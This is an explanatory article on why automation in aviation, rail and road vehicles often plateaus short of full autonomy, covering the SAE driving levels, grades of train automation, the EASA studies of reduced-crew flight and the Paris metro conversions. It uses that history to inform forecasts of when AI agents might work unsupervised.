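# Why partial automation often stops short of full autonomy, and what that implies for AI timelines

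## What counts as partial automation, and what as full autonomy?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and it rarely happens in one step. Autopilots, automatic trains, driverless mine trucks and self-driving cars each took over most of an operator's work years or decades before anyone removed the operator. Airliners and most trains still have one. The usual explanations for keeping an operator include rare situations that machines handle badly, the need for a human backup, the cost of removing the last worker, liability law, regulation and opposition from unions.

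The history of automation has drawn new interest because of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing software. An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as agents doing a certain job without supervision. Agents have been in commercial use for only a few years, so forecasters look to older machines, whose records are long enough to show how much time passed between a machine doing most of a job and doing the whole job alone.

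Under partial automation, a machine does much of a job, but a person must be on duty for the job to be completed safely, or at all. Under full autonomy, the machine does the whole job within stated conditions, and no one has to be ready to take over immediately. A plateau is a long period in which the machine's share of the work is high but the number of people required hardly falls.

### Share of the work, staffing and spread

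"This job is 90% automated" can mean that a machine does 90% of the work. Listeners often take it to mean that the job needs few people, or that the machine is used nearly everywhere. Any of these three things can change without the others changing.

US airliners must have at least two pilots, even though automation can do most of the flying. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), pilots of modern aircraft load a route into the flight management system, and the automation can then control the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, though they had no industry-wide data to check the figure. The highest level in the report's table of automation levels is "full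 auto-flight". Yet the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a minimum crew of two pilots for US airline operations, and the copy on CustomsMobile, checked in February 2026, has the same minimum.

On a five-hour flight with two pilots, the airline pays for ten pilot-hours. If automation flies 90% of the time, the pilots fly manually for half an hour. Raising the share to 99% cuts manual flying to three minutes, but the airline still pays for ten pilot-hours. The pilots spend the rest of the flight monitoring, and they have to be aboard because nobody can join an aircraft mid-flight when something goes wrong. A harbour pilot, by contrast, can board a ship for the difficult last miles and leave afterwards, because everyone knows in advance where those miles are. So even a small amount of leftover work can keep a full crew in place if it might come up at any moment.

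How widely a system is used is also separate from how much of the job it automates. Autopilots are standard across airline fleets, but airliners still carry two pilots. Some metro lines run with no staff on the train, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges* dates such service back more than 30 years. *What is Automatic Train Operation* (2025), from the trade site Railway News, puts the worldwide total at more than 1,000 km of metro line. These lines are fully automated but are still a very small part of the world's railways.

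### The levels for road vehicles

The common scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the scale on two functions, the driving task and the fallback. The driving task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not strategic choices such as where to go and when. The fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. It may end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

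| Level | 2021 name | What the machine does while engaged | Who is the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warnings or momentary intervention at most | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The whole driving task, under limited conditions | A person who must respond to an alert |
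| 4 | High driving automation | The whole driving task and the fallback, under limited conditions | The system: **here the person stops being the backup** |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a human driver could cope | The system |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the important one for staffing because the system no longer needs a person to take over when something goes wrong. It already does all the ordinary driving at Level 3. When a Level 3 traffic-jam system comes upon a crash scene on a motorway, it issues an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person in the driver's seat then takes over and steers around the wreckage. When a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a serious fault, it switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, with no action from anyone inside. A system that can pull over by itself only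 on roads with a clear shoulder remains at Level 3.

SAE International has had to clarify the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 more than once. Its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) listed a clearer distinction between the two among the main changes in that year's edition. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, replaces short labels such as "conditional" and "high" with descriptions of what the human must do. Human driving is "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3 and "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4.

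Under that wording, a person may still have to drive to get home. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes between having to drive when prompted in order to stay safe and having to do so in order to reach your destination. A Level 4 motorway system falls into the second category. If the passenger sleeps through the prompt at the exit, the car stops safely, but the passenger will be late.

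An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 1 on a side street and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level also depends on the roles the driver and the system are designed to have, not on how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 2 system is still the driver, and the manufacturer determines the feature's level when it decides what the feature is for. A hundred trips without human help are not enough to conclude that a car is Level 4, because they don't show what would have happened if the system had failed.

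SAE International calls its document a taxonomy, not a safety standard, but governments have begun to attach legal duties to the levels. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported in September that China had published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

### The grades for trains

Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA). The International Association of Public Transport devised it, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later took it over. The current standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers urban passenger lines from non-automated operation at GoA1 to unattended operation at GoA4. Some engineers add a GoA0 for trams that a driver runs by sight. The table follows the division of work in *The partner you can trust to build your automated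 metro* (2023), a brochure from the rail engineering firm SYSTRA. The attendant's duties at GoA3 come from Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*.

| Grade | What the machine does | Who is the backup on the train |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Enforces safety limits while the driver handles power, brakes and doors | Driver |
| GoA2 | Also handles power and brakes; the driver closes the doors | Driver in the cab |
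| GoA3 | Also supervises the track | An attendant, who works the doors and drives in an emergency |
| GoA4 | Also manages the doors | Nobody: **here the person aboard stops being the backup** |

At GoA3, unlike GoA2, the train has no driver in the cab, and passengers may well call it driverless. But the operator still has to put a qualified person on every train, so the wage saving may be small. A train can run with no railway staff aboard only at GoA4. Even then, people in a control centre oversee the line, and others go out to trains that break down.

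The numbers on the two scales do not match exactly, but machines take over tasks in a similar order on both. They first control motion, at Level 2 and GoA2, while a person monitors. Next they also do the monitoring, while a person remains available. Last, they become responsible for handling failures.

### The operating domain

Each level from 1 to 4 in the car table applies only under certain conditions. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain, or "operating domain" for short. It can include geography, weather, speed, time of day, road type and the state of the lane markings. Examples in the 2021 taxonomy include a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on a prescribed route.

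Both could qualify for Level 4, as could a taxi service covering several large cities in rain and darkness. The level depends on who handles failures within the domain, not on the domain's size. Since the manufacturer sets the domain, a company can in principle reach Level 4 early by choosing an easy place to operate, then spend many years expanding the domain. Most of the engineering effort may go into that expansion, even though the level stays the same.

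Level 5 removes the special restrictions, but SAE International still refers to "all conditions in which humans can drive", which excludes a flooded road or a blizzard that would stop a competent driver. Below that level, any autonomy is limited to a particular domain. This is easy to forget with railways, because builders shape the domain along with the train. A metro line with its own tunnels, no level crossings and doors at the platform edge excludes most of what a car would have to deal with. An unattended metro train is fully autonomous in the sense that matters for staffing, but a street tram with the same control system would not be.

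For this reason, "full autonomy" here covers Level 4 and GoA4, although SAE International used "full" only for Level 5. Under the stricter usage, every working driverless taxi would count as a partial success. That would also obscure whether employers can stop paying someone to sit in each vehicle, which is the change they care about. SAE International lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms, partly because people use them so differently.

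### Three situations that people call a plateau

When commentators describe a technology as stuck short of autonomy, they may have any of three situations in mind.

**The person stays aboard.** Airliners are the standard example. The machine's share of the work has risen for decades, but each aircraft still carries a crew. Similarly, the driver of a car with a Level 2 system has less to do but cannot leave the seat or nap. Improvements in the machine may bring safety, comfort or fuel savings without reducing labour.

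**The person moves to a remote control room.** This can look like full autonomy to a bystander, and sometimes it is. The 2021 taxonomy distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time, which SAE International does not count as driving automation. A remote assistant advises the vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. For example, if a driverless car stops in front of a large object, the assistant may look through its cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The taxonomy also allows for a Level 3 vehicle whose human backup sits in an office, so an empty driver's seat does not prove that a car has reached Level 4.

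According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, which reports guidance from an industry safety consortium, remote assistants have no responsibility for safety-critical functions. If so, frequent calls for help would be a cost problem rather than a safety problem, unless a confused vehicle fails to call when it should. The distinction is useful, but the bag example makes it somewhat less clear, because an assistant who mistakes a concrete block for a bag has given dangerous advice.

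The cost depends on the staffing ratio, the number of machines that one human supervisor looks after. A remote driver who must watch one vehicle continuously saves no labour compared with a driver on board. If each vehicle needs help for three minutes in every hour, one assistant could serve at most 20 vehicles, and fewer in practice, since calls overlap and stranded passengers will not wait long. Cutting the need to 18 seconds an hour raises the maximum to 200. Remote staffing therefore falls gradually as the vehicles improve, whereas a crew aboard every vehicle stays the same size until someone removes it. Even a driverless fleet needs staff to dispatch, repair and clean vehicles and to deal with the police after a crash.

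**The machine works alone in only a few places.** In these cases the vehicle runs without a crew, but its operating domain covers only a small part of the trade. A driverless taxi service in a few districts leaves drivers elsewhere with the same work as before, and may barely change national employment figures. Further progress depends on opening new places, each of which may need mapping, testing, permits and a depot. The technology's improvement in its first city is a poor guide to how fast that will happen.

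## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

In the late 1940s, an airliner on a long route could have five people in the cockpit: a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airliners designed since the 1980s have needed only the captain and the first officer. The way the other three jobs disappeared helps explain why the first officer's has been much harder to remove.

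### How the crew shrank

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood out on a wing, and a gyroscopic stabiliser kept the aircraft level. A spinning gyroscope holds its orientation, so when the aircraft tilted around it, the device detected the difference and moved the control surfaces to correct the tilt. This relieved pilots of the tiring work of flying straight and level, but it didn't eliminate any crew positions because that work was only part of anyone's job.

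Automatic landing took another half-century. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger service, at London Heathrow. Fog often closed London's airports, so the airline had good reason to pay for the equipment. The Trident's system had three parallel channels, so that if one was faulty, the other two could override it. In the early 1980s, airliners gained flight management computers that could store a whole route and calculate economical speeds and altitudes along it.

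These inventions did little to shrink the crew. Radio operators left when voice radio became clear enough for pilots to talk to controllers themselves. Navigators left when inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's accelerations, made star sightings unnecessary. Each of these crew members had a separate task that new equipment could take over completely.

The flight engineer had a broader job, watching a large panel of gauges for the engines, fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure, and adjusting those systems throughout the flight. Designers automated many of the adjustments and replaced the gauges with screens that alert the pilots when something is wrong. But removing the engineer also required a political settlement. Until 1965 the FAA required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds. It then based the requirement on workload instead of weight,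 and the two-pilot DC-9 and Boeing 737 followed. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member, and some airlines flew the 737 with three.

The dispute peaked after the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots in 1980. ALPA threatened a nationwide walkout. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force on crew size, which concluded that July that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member would not make it safer. It concluded the same about the next generation, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. ALPA accepted the result, and Boeing converted early 767s it had begun building with an engineer's station. By 1989 even the 747 came in a two-pilot version.

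The task force could draw on more than a decade of two-pilot jet flights, so it did not have to rely on predictions. The two remaining pilots could still check each other's work, and either could take over if the other fell ill. Even so, the change spread only as fast as airlines bought new aircraft. Most older 747s kept their flight engineers until the planes were retired.

### What the pilots do on an ordinary flight

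Pilots taxi the aircraft and normally take off by hand. They usually switch on the autopilot in the first minutes of the climb, and it holds the course, height and speed they set. They enter each change air traffic control asks for, route the aircraft around storms, check the fuel, and lower the flaps and landing gear. They make most landings by hand and use automatic landing mainly in poor visibility. Automatic landing requires a suitably equipped runway and winds within set limits.

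The two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, mostly through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring handles the radio and checks what the other does. If the autopilot disconnects, as it did before the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, the pilot flying has to take manual control immediately.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) noted that automatic taxiing and take-off were still at the research stage, although Airbus had demonstrated an automatic take-off using cameras in 2020. But cruise already involves so little manual flying that manufacturers chose it as the first phase of flight to try with a smaller crew.

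### The European study of one pilot in cruise

Very long flights carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep. Airlines could fly some of these routes with fewer pilots under "extended minimum-crew operations", in which two pilots would take off and land together but take turns resting during the cruise, leaving one alone at the controls. The news site Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of the idea between 2019 and 2022, and that such flights might begin as soon as 2027 or 2028.

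EASA commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with the German centre DLR among its partners. In June 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) set out the answer to the study's main question of whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, and an A350 simulator to study normal flight and equipment failures.

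In the simulated flights, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, which included waking up, a 15-minute recovery period and a briefing before returning to work. During the recovery period, that pilot could not act or join in decisions. If a serious problem arose, the pilot flying was supposed to end the solo period early and call the other back.

**Incapacitation.** Pilots can notice a colleague's collapse more easily than confusion or drowsiness. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe tiredness. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours. The figure relies on pilots' memories and leaves out cases the colleague missed.

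In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague simulated subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could match a human colleague across the full range of symptoms. A camera can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and poor light may defeat it, and pilots may reject more intrusive equipment. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might discover the problem many minutes late, and freighters have no flight attendants.

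In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Tiredness is already common with two pilots on duty. *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (Brussels Times, 2026) described a survey of 7,200 pilots, 76% of whom reported a "microsleep" on duty in the previous month. The survey was commissioned by the European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' union body that opposes smaller crews, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. But if the true figure is even a fraction of that, having a second pilot in the cockpit matters a good deal. Manufacturers can reply that solo cruise would give pilots more chances to sleep properly, but the researchers could not tell whether it would leave them better rested overall.

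**Sleep inertia** is the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking, and earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. The pilots in the simulator struggled to follow even the 15-minute recovery rule, especially when the person waking was the captain. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.

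**Cross-checking.** In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot alone in the cockpit chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable actions for mistakes, such as a wrongly entered number, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who can question a decision.

Toilet breaks were also a problem. The pilot flying could not leave the seat during the 150-minute solo period, but healthy pilots go an average of only a little over two hours between breaks.

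Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone in normal cruise rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test did not include the hardest case, a fire that starts while one pilot is resting. The test also had few participants.

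EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits when one pilot flies alone during cruise. It did not find that solo cruise is dangerous. The new arrangement had to be shown to be as safe as the existing one, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing for it. A better cockpit could change the result, but it would have to solve several unrelated problems at once.

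EASA has delayed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* also puts the decision at the end of the decade. In the meantime, EASA wants manufacturers to prove, on flights with two pilots, a "smart cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload. Such flights would show how often the alarms are wrong or late, but less about how a tired pilot behaves when alone for two hours. Regulators might therefore still lack the kind of record that the 1981 task force had.

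### One pilot for the whole flight

Removing the first officer entirely would be harder because there would be no resting pilot to call back to the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot flight cited US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases in the same period, and each time the other pilot landed safely. The two figures are not comparable rates, and few small aircraft of the 1980s had much automation. Still, it would be hard for any replacement to match the second pilots' record in those 51 cases.

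If the only pilot collapses on approach, an automatic system has to detect this almost immediately, take control and land. If the pilot collapses earlier in the flight, the system also has to choose an airport and navigate there. Rutten and colleagues therefore concluded that an airliner with one pilot must be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. So an airline would have to buy nearly all the technology needed for a pilotless aircraft to save one of two salaries. Removing the flight engineer required no comparable technology.

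There are ways to keep a human backup without a second pilot in the cockpit, but each gives up part of the saving or adds a new risk:

- **A trained flight attendant or other employee on board** could land the aircraft in an emergency. The airline would have to put such a person on every flight and keep their flying skills fresh.
- **A pilot on the ground assigned to one flight** could do the first officer's work throughout, but the airline would still pay for two pilots and would make communication between them harder.
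- **A pilot on the ground shared among several flights** could save labour. That person might have to go suddenly from boredom to an emergency, over a radio link that must resist failure and attack.

Small aircraft, including some business jets, already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower safety standard for them, partly because an airliner may carry ten or a hundred times as many people.

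### The saving, and who wants it

The financial case for having one pilot during cruise is weaker than it first appears. Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's cost categories would not change, while equipment, procedures and training would cost more. Airlines could save money if regulators allowed the same two pilots to work longer flights, but the researchers found no sign that regulators planned to.

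Suppose a first officer costs an airline $200 per flight hour, including training and benefits. Removing the first officer from a two-hour flight with 180 seats would save $400, or about $2.20 a seat. At $300 an hour, the saving on a ten-hour flight with 300 seats would be $10 a seat. An aircraft that flies 3,500 hours a year would save $700,000 at $200 an hour, before the cost of any new equipment. A fleet of 300 such aircraft would save $210 million a year.

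A saving of $400 per short flight is enough to interest an airline, but if a crash costs $1 billion in total, one additional crash in 2.5 million such flights would cancel it. Fatal airline accidents happen only about once in several million flights, so it would take an enormous number of flights to prove that a smaller crew had not caused such an increase.

Manufacturers have argued for solo cruise mainly as a way to manage pilots' rest. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus argued that its technology would help crews organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. The trade magazine AviTrader named the A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, as suitable aircraft because they exceed minimum safety standards. Airlines have been more cautious in public. Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on the idea but said in 2021 that it had not decided to use it.

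Pilots' unions reject any reduction in crew size. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, called it "a dangerous idea", as Goytia reported, and the ECA blamed commercial interests for the proposal. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) described smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*. It announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers were joining the pilots' campaign.

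The EASA study confirmed several of the problems that unions raise, though unions also have jobs to protect. The dispute also made the agency careful about publicity. Ferraiuolo (2025) recorded in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project stayed off LinkedIn and out of public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. The project's consultation group included pilots' associations, airlines and manufacturers.

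### Small aircraft and cargo

The most concrete US rule change of 2026 moved towards requiring more pilots. Since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one person fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in September, ended the practice. A review had found falsified records, incomplete paperwork and improper pilot checks, and 13 of 14 training providers in one category had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

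The FAA also compared accidents over 18 years and found that Cessna Citations designed for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of Cessna jets designed for one. The agency calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use could explain some of the gap, as could poor training. Because all the flights had only one pilot, the comparison doesn't show what a second would have prevented. It does suggest that a cockpit designed for two pilots is poorly suited to one, which is also the weakness of current airliners for solo cruise.

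The decision may not be final. In October, Ryan (2026) reported in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had said extra training and aircraft modifications could merit consideration. Days later, AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reported that Bedford had acknowledged the decision seemed abrupt but defended it as the result of years of data.

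Small aircraft have meanwhile gained an automated backup for the pilot. The FAA first approved Garmin's emergency landing system in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The two pilots aboard were conscious and chose to leave the system on.

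If a small plane's only pilot collapses, the passengers will almost certainly die, so a system that lands safely 95% of the time would be a large improvement. In an airliner, the same system would replace a second pilot who nearly always lands safely, so a 5% failure rate would be disastrous. The technology can therefore save lives in small aircraft for years before it is good enough to replace a pilot in an airliner.

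Cargo flights avoid the risk to passengers, but people on the ground and in other aircraft are still at risk. In November 2023 the US company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising. That was a short test flight, which is much less demanding than a daily freight service among other traffic. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) mentions completely autonomous cargo aircraft among the developments that will challenge regulators.

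EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular uses while companies demonstrated cockpit systems. The 2026 safety plan schedules the first general specifications for 2027. These will build on guidance for AI that assists people or works alongside them, so they will be more immediately useful for aircraft with pilots than for those without.

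## Why are some metros driverless while most trains have drivers?

Driving a train is easier to automate than flying an airliner. The train cannot steer, its route is known in advance, and signals keep other trains at a distance. Some trains have driven themselves between stations since the 1960s, and passengers have ridden in trains with no staff aboard since 1981. But by the end of 2023, only about a tenth of the world's metro length used such trains, and main-line trains still had drivers almost everywhere. So most of the explanation must lie outside driving technology.

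### From the Victoria line to Paris line 4

When London's Victoria line opened in 1968, its trains accelerated, kept to the speed limit and stopped at the platforms automatically. An operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons to start the train, an arrangement classed as GoA2 on the rail automation scale.

Paris did the same on a larger scale. Its transport operator, RATP, first experimented with automatic driving in 1952 and had equipped 90% of the metro network for it by 1979, with staff still aboard, according to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026).

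The first fully automated line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, as Rail UK noted. It carried small rubber-tyred trains along a viaduct to an artificial island. Lille, in northern France, followed in 1983 with two-car trains and doors along the platform edge. Line 14 in Paris, which opened in 1998, was the first high-capacity metro to run unattended. All three were new lines designed to run without drivers. RATP, the Paris operator, then converted two old lines, line 1 in 2012 and line 4 in 2023.

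Paris took 33 years to go from automatic driving on most of its network to removing the drivers from one old line. Of the 16 Paris lines that RATP expects to be running in 2035, only five will be unattended.

### What a line needs once the driver has gone

Computers are already better than people at the driving itself. *Automation in urban public transportation* (Brodeo, 2016) gives an error rate of about one per 1,000 hours for a human operator, or one per 10,000 with good training, and less than one per billion hours for an automatic system. The figure for automatic systems looks like a design target, since no metro has run long enough to measure it, but the gap is very large.

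A GoA2 driver also watches the track, closes the doors, deals with breakdowns and leads passengers out of a stranded train. An unattended line needs equipment or other staff for each of these jobs.

Most driverless metro lines keep people off the track with platform doors, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. In 2018, 77% of stations on driverless lines had these doors, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). The other stations rely on sensors that stop approaching trains when a person or object falls onto the track. Someone can get trapped between the platform doors and the train, so Line 1 in Paris has detectors in that gap.

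When a driverless train fails, controllers try to restart its systems remotely. If they cannot, another train may push it to a station, or staff have to go out to it. Evacuation is even harder without a crew. STRMTG, the French safety authority for metros, points out in its guidance that the operator can only guess how many people need to leave the trains and how long that will take. Passengers may also climb out before anyone reaches them, so new metro tunnels have a safe walkway beside the track.

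An attendant on the train makes some of this equipment unnecessary. London's Docklands Light Railway has run at GoA3 since 1987, with a "train captain" aboard and no platform doors. *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train*, a 2021 article on the specialist transport site London Reconnections, says British regulators would insist on the doors if the line were built today.

### How fast driverless metros have spread

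At the end of 2018 there were 1,026 km of driverless metro on 64 lines, or 7% of the world's metro length. UITP expected the total to triple by 2023 and to pass 3,800 km by 2028. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) reports 2,279 km at the end of 2023, or 11% of metro length. The total had slightly more than doubled since 2018, but was about 800 km short of the 2023 forecast.

China accounts for more than half of the shortfall. UITP had expected it to have over 1,200 km of driverless line by 2023, but it had 32% of the world total, or about 730 km.

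Older, more modest forecasts did better. International Railway Journal reported an earlier UITP forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, and Brodeo, also using UITP data, gave 2,328 km for the same year. The world passed 2,200 km about two years early. The 2018 forecast relied on confirmed projects and planned opening dates, and large rail projects often open late.

These comparisons are approximate because UITP changed its definition. The 2018 report counted lines whose trains could carry at least 100 passengers. The 2025 edition also requires at least two cars per train, and its chart shows 953 km for 2018 instead of 1,026. In the revised data, length grew 2.4 times in five years.

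Rollingstock World reported a separate study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that counted only 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of metro length. That is close to the 1,720 km in UITP's newer series for the end of 2021, so the study may have used older data or defined a metro more narrowly. None of these counts shows the tripling that was forecast.

According to the same statistics, the world's metros grew by about 3,160 km from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, and driverless metros grew by about 1,000 km, so roughly two-thirds of the growth still had staff on the trains. The driverless share of new construction is rising, however, and RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, called driverless operation "increasingly the baseline choice" for new lines.

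### Why old lines keep their drivers

A city that builds a new line has to buy tunnels, stations, signals and trains anyway, so designing them for unattended operation adds comparatively little to the cost. The engineers can make the platforms straight, order identical trains and leave room for a walkway.

To make an old line driverless, the operator has to replace equipment that may still work. Metro trains and signals often last 40 years or more, and they rarely wear out at the same time. International Railway Journal reported UITP's view that an operator can recover the cost of conversion within a decade if it converts when the old equipment reaches the end of its life. An operator that has just bought conventional trains may have to wait a generation for its next such opportunity.

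Few older metros have converted to driverless operation so far. In 2021 London Reconnections counted four conversions, although more than 100 of the world's metro systems date from before 2000. Conversions made up less than 7% of the growth that UITP expected by 2028. UITP still expected the market for conversions to grow, because over 140 lines from the 1970s and 1980s were coming due for renewal. Several old metros have begun conversions, including Madrid on its line 6, according to Community of Metros' *Research*.

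Metro operators face little competitive pressure to remove drivers, because no rival can dig a second set of tunnels under the same streets and undercut their fares with driverless trains. Removing drivers also saves little per passenger. If a driver costs £60 an hour and the train carries 600 people in that hour, the driver costs 10p per passenger.

Partial automation also weakens the case for going further. Operators of busy metros mainly want to run more trains, and automatic driving with a person in the cab already lets them do that. The Victoria line runs more than 30 trains an hour at GoA2. Removing the driver brings further benefits, such as being able to add trains at short notice when a concert ends, but on many lines the operator already has much of the gain. Boris Johnson made this argument as Mayor of London in 2010, telling London Assembly members that he would "rather prioritise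 capacity" than pay for driverless trains, although he demanded them as prime minister ten years later.

### How Paris converted line 1

Line 1 opened in 1900 and is the busiest in Paris. By the early 2000s its signalling dated from 1956, its control centre from 1967 and its automatic driving equipment from 1972, so its operator, RATP, faced a large renewal bill whether or not it kept the drivers. RATP's engineers described the project in *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012).

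RATP and the regional transport authority approved the conversion of Paris Métro Line 1 to driverless trains in 2004, according to RATP's *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). Major works lasted from September 2007 to April 2011. Driverless trains began carrying passengers alongside conventional ones on 3 November 2011, five months after the date given in UITP's *Full automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro* (2010). The last drivers left at the end of 2012, as planned, eight years after approval.

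RATP did not want to close a line with 750,000 passengers a day, so its contractors carried out 13,500 separate jobs mostly at night, in shifts of about three hours. One mundane difficulty was that the builders worked to the nearest centimetre and the maker of the platform doors to the nearest millimetre, so the project needed a special brace to join their work. Another was that drivers had to walk through the depot to reach their trains while other trains moved around it automatically.

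Limited testing was a bigger handicap. RATP could run line 14 without passengers for six months before it opened, but managed only the equivalent of one day on line 1. Faults that a longer trial might have caught turned up in service, including trains that stopped communicating or lost track of their position. For over a year, the line had short, frequent delays from the old system as well as very rare but usually long delays from the new one.

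Fourtune and colleagues expected unattended running to cut the cost of each car-kilometre by 30% and to repay the added investment in less than ten years. The budget had overrun by about 5%. Four years later, Brodeo gave the payback period as 15 years. The first estimate leaves out the cost of the renewal that the line needed anyway. On a line with newer equipment, the savings would have to cover far more of the cost.

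RATP also settled the staffing questions before it committed to the change. It signed an agreement with the workforce in 2007, and by February 2012 it had needed three agreements and two amendments to keep the trains running during the change, according to RATP (2012). Drivers moved to other lines as the driverless trains arrived. Such moves are easier in a large network, where other lines always need drivers, but would be harder if RATP converted many lines at once.

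Experience has not made conversion much quicker. Work on line 4 lasted from 2016 to late 2023. RATP Dev reported that after the conversion, the line's peak-hour service delivery rose from 91% to 102%, and that nobody trespassed on the track in 2024. On line 13, the regional authority voted for automation in 2022, and RATP expects to finish by 2035. Railway Gazette reported that Siemens won the contract in August 2025, and that RATP's chief executive called the project the first conversion of a steel-wheeled metro from GoA2 to GoA4.

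### Why London did not follow

Much of the London Underground runs at GoA2, but converting it further is very hard. The deep Tube tunnels are too narrow for an escape walkway. Some platforms, such as those at Bank, curve so sharply that platform doors would obstruct the trains. At Turnham Green, District and Piccadilly line trains may need to use the same platform, but their doors are in different places. Each problem has a solution, as London Reconnections acknowledged, but the operator has to solve all of a line's problems before it can remove the driver from any of its trains.

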